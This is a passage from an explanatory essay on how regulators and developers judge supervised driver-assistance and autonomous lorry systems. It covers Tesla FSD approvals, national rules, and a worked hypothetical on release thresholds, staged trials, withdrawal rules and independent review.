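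Outsiders can't test the RDW's answer, however. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, published on 6 August, reports that the RDW would not publicly explain how it evaluated the system or why it concluded the system was safe. The RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval, which limits what it can disclose. That may justify withholding software details, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold the number of collisions in each comparison group or the definition of a relevant incident.

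The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects to both the secrecy and the system. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, it argues that no public evidence supports the RDW's claim that correct use improves road safety. It adds that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It had earlier asked countries not to authorise the system before open deliberation and evidence from Dutch roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026).

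The other countries can reasonably ask for Dutch evidence first, because they lose little by waiting. Not every country can do this, since one has to go first and decide on test data alone. The RDW would answer more of the ETSC's objection if it published the monthly reports.

The ETSC also objected that drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit. The system originally allowed a margin of up to 50%, so a car on a 130 km/h motorway could in theory have driven at 195 km/h. Tesla's speed study examined 708 moments when the system was exceeding the limit it had detected. In nearly all of them, the car was no faster than the typical vehicle nearby. But the study included only moments with another vehicle travelling ahead or behind in the same direction, so it doesn't cover empty roads. Keeping up with traffic can also be illegal even when it is safer than driving slowly.

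Governments and Tesla settled by negotiation how far the system may exceed speed limits. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Sweden's Transport Administration said the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed. Germany agreed a maximum of 10% over the limit with Tesla in October. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the RDW approved that cap on 3 November at Tesla's request. The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026).

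The RDW later approved stricter driver monitoring too. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* lists warnings that come sooner and a requirement that, above 130 km/h, drivers hold the wheel. The RDW tested the update on its track and on public roads and found no adverse effects. The invented company should expect an authority to examine changes to the supervisor's alerts as well as to the controller.

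EU-wide approval is still undecided. The responsible committee's agenda for 15 December 2026 lists the system "with possible vote", and on 1 December ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote on that date as only possible. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) counts twelve countries that already allow the system, with 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, short of both thresholds.

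Eleven of the twelve recognised the Dutch approval, so their approvals don't represent eleven further test programmes. TechCentral.ie cites the Danish road authority as saying that if the EU rejected the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end.

### The United States and California

In the US, no authority would have to approve the hypothetical lorry's lane-change feature in advance. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, none of which requires evidence that a Level 2 system drives well. The company could therefore start supervised driving without showing anyone its shadow logs or acceptance rates.

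The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after systems are in use. Since 2021, a standing order has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was active within the previous 30 seconds. Tesla's collision study uses a five-second window. If a supervisor took control ten seconds before such a crash, the study would count it as manual driving, but NHTSA's order would still cover it. A longer window includes more crashes that the system contributed to, but also more unrelated ones.

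These reports don't give a crash rate, because manufacturers don't have to report how far their customers drove with the system. They are more useful for finding patterns that deserve an investigation. The ETSC's letter mentions two federal investigations of FSD, one into running red lights and the other into failures to warn the driver. NHTSA can demand records during an investigation and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect.

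If the lorries in the invented example began pulling out in front of motorcycles, investigators could use shadow and acceptance data to check whether reviewers had seen the same error before the controller was promoted. A company whose shadow logs recorded 31 dangerous lane changes would have to explain what it had done about them.

Comparisons with official statistics also need care. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed. The federal data had a separate category for airbag crashes, which would have allowed a more direct comparison.

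California issues permits in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and then for deployment. The permits apply to vehicles that developers intend to reach Level 3 or above, so the invented company would need them only if it were developing a driverless lorry. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed opening the permits to heavy lorries and setting minimum test distances for each stage.

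Shadow driving doesn't count as autonomous testing under the permits. Tesla, for example, reported no autonomous test miles in California for 2017, despite its large shadow-mode programme. The rule is sensible because a safety driver has nothing to correct in shadow mode. Developers can still use shadow data to decide where to test, and acceptance data to choose what to teach their safety drivers.

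### Britain and China

Britain regulates trials of automated vehicles separately from their sale. The government's code of practice on automated vehicle trialling allows developers to test on public roads without a special permit if a driver or operator is ready to take control, the vehicle is roadworthy and insured, and the trial follows existing law. The code calls for a safety case and earlier testing in safer settings, such as private tracks, but does not set a minimum distance or a maximum collision rate.

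This route has the clearest use for shadow and acceptance data. The invented company could include its estimate of 48 dangerous choices in its safety case to show how often its supervisors would need to step in. It could cite the drivers' refusal of only 60% of dangerous suggestions as the reason for retraining them. Both figures would help justify the length of the first trial and its safeguards, though neither would prove that supervised control was safe.

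Permission to hold a trial doesn't allow the company to sell the feature or use it without limits. The lorry must first meet Britain's vehicle approval rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't replace those rules here, because its authorisation process is for vehicles that can drive themselves without a person monitoring them.

China approves vehicle models before sale and has tightened its control of software updates. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a car with driver assistance, the industry ministry told manufacturers to test such systems thoroughly before release and not to test them on customers through unapproved updates. In 2019, Tesla enabled automatic lane changes through a software update. A company in China would have to satisfy the authorities before doing the same.

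In September 2025, the ministry published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2 systems. The draft proposed track tests, road tests, checks of the manufacturer's documents and requirements for monitoring drivers. Under such a standard, shadow data could support the documents but could not replace a failed or missing test. A high acceptance rate would be even weaker evidence, since the tests measure what the vehicle does and whether the system keeps its driver attentive.

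These rules change often, so the hypothetical company should check which versions are in force when it applies. It should also ask each authority early which collisions to count and what to compare them with, because it can't recover data its lorries never logged.

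## Deciding, releasing in steps and withdrawing

A threshold sheet gives a result for each kind of evidence, but people still have to turn those results into one decision. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how a company should build the case that its vehicles are ready.

### Which results can block a promotion

Suppose the invented company calculates a weighted average, with 30% for the agreement rate (97 out of 100), 30% for the acceptance rate (92), 20% for distance (100, because the lorries drove as far as planned) and 20% for the share of dangerous suggestions that drivers did not accept (60). The result is 89 out of 100, which looks like a pass even though drivers accepted 40% of the dangerous suggestions. The friendlier display described earlier, which led to a quarter more dangerous lane changes, would lower the score by only about one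 point.

Averaging lets plenty of one kind of evidence make up for a lack of another, even though a million more km in shadow mode won't help a supervisor notice a motorcycle. The agreement and acceptance rates also both come mostly from easy moments, so averaging them counts much the same favorable evidence twice.

Some results should therefore block the promotion on their own:

- a severe disagreement that nobody has explained
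- a counterfactual estimate above the limit
- a failed test of how drivers treat dangerous suggestions, or of how supervisors catch errors
- missing permission from the authorities

Too little driving in one slice blocks only that slice. The agreement rate, the acceptance rate and the total distance can add support, but they can't cancel a failure.

Severe disagreements need their own rule because they are easy to miss in a count. Three of the controller's dangerous choices in the shadow logs would probably have caused a crash. Three is far below the limit of 50, but if engineers can't explain one of them, they can't predict how often it will happen again.

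Aurora, a US developer of driverless lorries, had reached 97% on its readiness measure for the Dallas to Houston route by the end of October 2024, but said it would not launch until it had closed its safety case. In May 2025, it announced that it had closed the case before starting driverless operations.

Waymo relies more on judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies to each release, including predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules and cybersecurity. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation. The researchers agree that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, but they don't give any criterion a formal veto. Senior staff weigh all twelve together, and a single failing indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have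 blocked whole deployments.

This is reasonable for a company with overlapping criteria and data from many earlier releases, because other results can help explain a failure. The invented company has only one kind of evidence about whether its supervisors catch errors, so if that test fails, no other result on the sheet can show that the supervisors are good enough. Fixed vetoes also make it harder for a manager with a launch date to argue away a failure.

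### The decision meeting

The company considers the whole claim at its first meeting and a narrower one at its second. All the results below are invented.

| Line of the sheet | First meeting: the whole claim | Second meeting: dry motorways in daylight, first four hours of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow comparison | 48 dangerous choices against a limit of 50, but one probable crash unexplained. **Blocked** | 12 in 1,000,000 km against a limit of 25, none towards a motorcyclist. **Pass** |
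| Counterfactual estimate | Upper limit of 39 per million km with a one-second reaction time, or just over 50 after correcting for the simulator's errors. **Blocked** | Upper limit of 45 with a 1.5-second reaction time, after the same correction. **Pass** |
| Operators' acceptance | Drivers refused 60% of dangerous suggestions. **Blocked** | 45 of 46 retrained drivers refused a planted one. **Pass** |
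| Exposure | Only 40,000 km of rain at night. **Slice removed** | Enough in dense traffic and near junctions. **Pass** |
| Supervisor tests | Upper limits of 7.7%, 12.4% and 21% in the first, fourth and eighth hours. **Blocked** | 7.7% in the first hour, and 8.6% in a new test of 120 drivers in the fourth. **Pass** |
| Authorities' requirements | No answer yet. **Blocked** | Written confirmation that covers a trial of version 4.2. **Pass** |
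| First supervised kilometres | None | None |

The company has to refuse supervised control at the first meeting. It may then use the first results to narrow the claim to the conditions in which the controller did well, but it can't use them to prove the narrower claim, because some of the good results will be due to luck. It keeps version 4.2, writes down the narrower domain and the 1.5-second reaction time, and collects fresh data for every criterion that failed. Engineers trace the controller's unexplained choice to spray that hid a car from the radar, which is another reason to exclude rain from the domain.

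The second meeting can approve a trial but not general use, because the last line is still empty. Favarò and colleagues similarly describe Waymo's approvals as more than a yes or no, since they also settle which conditions to include, how quickly to extend the release across the fleet, how far the vehicles may drive in total and how to divide that distance between cities.

A cap on distance limits the harm if the evidence is wrong. Suppose the trial is capped at 925,000 km before its main review, and the controller makes 45 dangerous choices per million km, the upper limit of the estimate. It would make about 42 during the trial. If supervisors miss 10% of them and one in 100 of the resulting lane changes injures someone, the chance of an injury is about 4%. If supervisors missed all of them, it would be about 34%.

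### What each limit protects against

The trial covers dry motorways in daylight, with 20 lorries and trained supervisors.

Limiting the trial to daylight makes it easier for supervisors to judge the speed of a car behind, and avoids the conditions in which the lorries have driven least. Limiting it to dry roads avoids spray and gives the driver behind more grip for braking. An ordinary weather forecast isn't precise enough to enforce the dry-road limit, so the software should block lane changes whenever the wipers are on.

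Using **twenty lorries** reduces the number of lane changes a new fault can affect before the company notices it. Under these limits, the lorries would drive about 17,000 km a week with the controller in charge and make about 33 automatic lane changes. If reviewers take a week to rate the recordings, a fault could affect all of those lane changes before anyone sees it. With 400 lorries, it could affect more than 600.

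**Trained supervisors** keep the trial within the conditions that the supervisor tests covered. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes separate safety cases for driving with and without a person in the cab. The supervised case includes claims about how operators are hired and trained, and whether they can control the vehicle.

The four-hour limit is only a rough protection against tired supervisors, since a lorry driver who slept badly may supervise poorly even in the first hour. Aurora points out that fixed limits on working hours ignore differences in sleep and in how demanding a route is, so it also monitors fatigue.

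These limits make the trial slow. If 72% of the fleet's driving is in dry daylight and half of that falls within the first four hours of a shift, each lorry contributes 3,600 km a month to the trial rather than 10,000, so the 20 lorries need nearly 13 months to cover 925,000 km. The company will be tempted to relax a limit halfway through, which would change the claim it is testing.

### Releasing in steps

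Many published projects began with a speed cap or a closed course. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used software trained in simulation to drive a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. They capped its speed at 15 km/h in initial testing and kept it within 0.8 metres of the lane centre. The van braked if it left a fixed area, lost its camera signal or received an invalid command, and the driving software could not override these checks. In simulation, the best of the three versions they transferred completed only 27% of its test routes without a collision or intervention. The cap made it reasonable to try such software on a real van, but success at 15 km/h is weak evidence of how it would perform at higher speeds.

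These limits wouldn't work unchanged on the lorries. A 0.8-metre limit would prevent every lane change, and a low speed would make lane changes more dangerous. In the earlier example of a car 45 metres behind, driving the lorry 20 km/h slower would raise the braking the car needs from 1.8 to 4.9 m/s². The van also braked automatically when its driver took the wheel, which could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. The invented company should require longer gaps at first, enforced by a separate check that the controller can't override.

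Karle and colleagues' Munich research car has a "high-dynamic" mode, which allows up to 130 km/h and removes the acceleration limits, and they use it only in testing areas. They also seek out situations at the edge of the software's abilities, which is a good way to find faults. But a release trial has to measure how often faults occur in normal service, so the lorry company should keep deliberate edge-case tests on the track and out of its trial figures.

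Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) describes the same order for lorries, with driverless operation on a closed course in October 2025 before any on public roads. Aurora began its commercial service on a single route. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that the launch followed a four-year pilot of more than 10,000 deliveries and 3 million miles. RAND calculated that a purely statistical case would need 275 million miles without a death. The pilot covered about 1% of that distance, so the decision also had to depend on other evidence.

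The invented company could use these steps:

| Step | Lorries and people | Conditions | Exposure before the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two lorries, with instructors in the surrounding cars | Test track | All planned tests of errors and overrides, loaded and empty |
| 2 | Five lorries, with a second person in each cab | Dry motorways in daylight, with longer gaps | 36,000 km, or about 72 lane changes |
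| 3 | 20 lorries, with one supervisor each | Dry motorways in daylight | 925,000 km, or about 1,850 lane changes |
| 4 | 20 lorries, then more | One new condition, such as darkness | A distance calculated for that condition |

Step 2 can reveal only gross faults, such as an override that acts late. Even if none of the 72 lane changes is dangerous, the true share of dangerous lane changes could still be as high as 4%, about 20 times the limit. Step 3 uses the sequential test described earlier, so 1,850 lane changes are enough only if none is dangerous.

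Removing the second person is a separate promotion for the controller, because the remaining supervisor no longer has anyone to help watch the road. Aurora used single operators only with software it was considering for release, and only after judging that the software performed well enough to do without a co-pilot. The lorry company should do the same, and start counting again at step 3.

In step 4, the company should add one condition at a time. If it added darkness and new drivers together and dangerous lane changes increased, it wouldn't know which to remove.

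### Withdrawal rules

The company has to write the rules for withdrawal before the first supervised kilometre. After an incident, waiting customers and a plausible explanation for why it won't happen again will make it harder to decide to withdraw.

| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A controller's lane change injures someone | All lorries return to advisory mode at once | Safety officer on duty |
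| The controller starts to move towards a motorcyclist or a vehicle alongside, even if the supervisor stops it | The same | Safety officer on duty |
| The controller changes lanes in rain, darkness or roadworks, or an override fails | The same | Safety officer on duty |
| Two dangerous lane changes in the first 810, or three in the first 1,730 | The trial has failed, and the lorries return to advisory mode | Nobody, because the rule is automatic |
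| The car behind brakes hard in five or more of a block of 100 lane changes | Supervised control pauses while the company investigates | Safety officer on duty |
| A supervisor repeatedly looks away from the road | That driver returns to advisory mode | Fleet manager |

A single event can trigger any of the first three rules, and that event may be bad luck. Even if the controller were no more dangerous than the fleet's ordinary driving, there would be about a 5% chance of an injury from a lane change in 925,000 km. Stopping is still right, because the lorries can return to advisory mode, whose risks the company knows. A false alarm wastes the company's time and money but puts few people in danger.

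The hard-braking rule is meant to give an earlier warning. Aurora tracks hard braking for this purpose and investigates when the rate differs from what it expects. In the invented data, the car behind brakes at more than 3 m/s² in 1% of lane changes. At that rate, the rule has about a 6% chance of raising a false alarm during a trial of 18 blocks. If the rate rose to 5%, the rule would have a 56% chance of detecting the increase in each block.

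One person should be able to stop the controller, but restarting it should require the agreement of several. Any supervisor can switch the controller off in their own lorry, and the safety officer can stop the whole fleet without consulting the development team. Only the board that approved the trial can restart it, after reading a written explanation of the cause. Aurora has a policy for grounding its test fleet and returning it to service, and any employee may report a problem that could justify grounding. Waymo can suspend part or all of its service under its field safety programme.

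The company also has to test the withdrawal itself. If a remote command switched the controller off halfway through a lane change, it would leave the lorry across two lanes with a driver who wasn't expecting to steer. The command should block new lane changes immediately but let the supervisor finish or cancel one already in progress.

### What to test again after an update

Evidence belongs to the version that produced it, but an update doesn't make all of it worthless. What the company has to repeat depends on what changed:

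| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| How the controller chooses lane changes | Review of new choices on old recordings, closed-loop simulation, supervised kilometres | Supervisor tests, if the new errors look like the old ones |
| How the software detects other vehicles | All of the above, plus track tests of detection | Supervisor tests, on the same condition |
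| Alerts or the override | Supervisor tests, track tests, supervised kilometres | Shadow comparison |
| Cameras or radar | Shadow comparison on new recordings, and everything that depends on it | The human drivers' baseline |

Waymo combines test data for the new version with data from earlier releases that it considers relevant to the new version's behaviour. It may add a separate review for a large change, such as a new set of sensors. Reusing earlier data saves a lot of driving, but the developer decides what counts as relevant. The invented company should write that decision down before it sees how the new version performs.

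Small changes can also come from suppliers. Aurora tracks the versions of both its own software and its suppliers' sensor firmware. Without such a record, a lorry company might not realise that a supplier's update had changed the radar's output.

Suppose that the company responds to a dangerous lane change with an emergency fix that makes the controller refuse all gaps shorter than 60 metres. The supervised count has to start again from zero, even though the new version only leaves out some lane changes, because the fix could make the controller stay in its lane when it should move over. That was the error in seven of the dangerous choices in the shadow logs.

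### Who judges the evidence

The invented company wrote its own thresholds, chose the reviewers and will profit if the controller passes. This conflict of interest matters even if nobody cheats, because one rating can change the result. The company's first shadow review estimated 48 dangerous choices, against a limit of 50. The estimate included clips reviewed at a rate of one in four, so one more dangerous rating among them would have raised it to 52 and the controller would have failed. Reviewers checked one in 50 of the clips in which neither the driver nor the controller changed lanes, so one more dangerous rating there would have added 50.

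The same conflict exists in the published examples. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) said that American companies would decide when their self-driving vehicles were safe for public roads unless Congress acted. *Aurora autonomous truck* (Lampinen, 2025) notes that Aurora tracked its progress towards launch with an in-house measure. A board of senior leaders makes Aurora's release decisions, in a process that also considers business and legal risk. If a requirement fails its test, the board can accept the remaining risk. Every developer has to accept some risk, but this means that a safety case can be closed even if some tests failed.

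A company can reduce the conflict internally by dividing the jobs among different people. At Waymo, specialists propose the targets and report the results, a committee reviews them, and a safety board approves both the targets and the release. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who developed and ran the methods, and another internal reviewer checks the team's work. This separation makes mistakes less likely to go unnoticed, but it offers less protection against pressure that affects the whole company, because all of these people work for Waymo.

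Outside reviews vary in what they cover. In 2024, TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, spent two months auditing Aurora, reading documents and interviewing the chief executive and randomly chosen employees. It confirmed that the safety management system was effective, which is evidence about how Aurora handles risk rather than how its lorries drive. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* similarly distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a safety case needs: product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence, which shows that people produced those results with enough rigour and independence.

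The safety company Edge Case examined the substance more closely. According to its announcement, it reviewed the structure of Aurora's whole safety case, then chose for itself which claims to check. This is better than letting the developer choose, but a sample can miss faulty claims. Aurora counts about 550 claims for driverless lorries owned and run by customers. If a reviewer checked 50 of them at random and found nothing wrong, as many as 30 of the 550 could still be faulty at 95% confidence. Reviewers should therefore check every claim whose failure could injure someone, and sample the rest.

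For the lorries, I would spend the money on an outside reviewer who receives a dated copy of the threshold sheet before the trial, recalculates the results from the raw logs, and has other experienced drivers rate a sample of the clips again without seeing the first ratings. During the trial, the reviewer should receive the figures every month, the interval the RDW chose for Tesla.

Independent review is expensive and slow. The reviewer has to learn an unfamiliar system and needs access to confidential software and recordings, and the review may delay a useful safety fix. Few people have the right expertise, and many of them work for developers. The developer usually pays for the review, so a reviewer who refuses approval too often may lose future work. The contract should therefore set a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome, and let the reviewer publish the conclusion and any disagreement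 with the company. A smaller project can buy a narrower check. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) describes one example, a contracted review of the project's safety concept.

The reviewer should advise, and a named person at the company should make the decision and sign it. Otherwise each side could approve the trial believing the other had taken responsibility for it.
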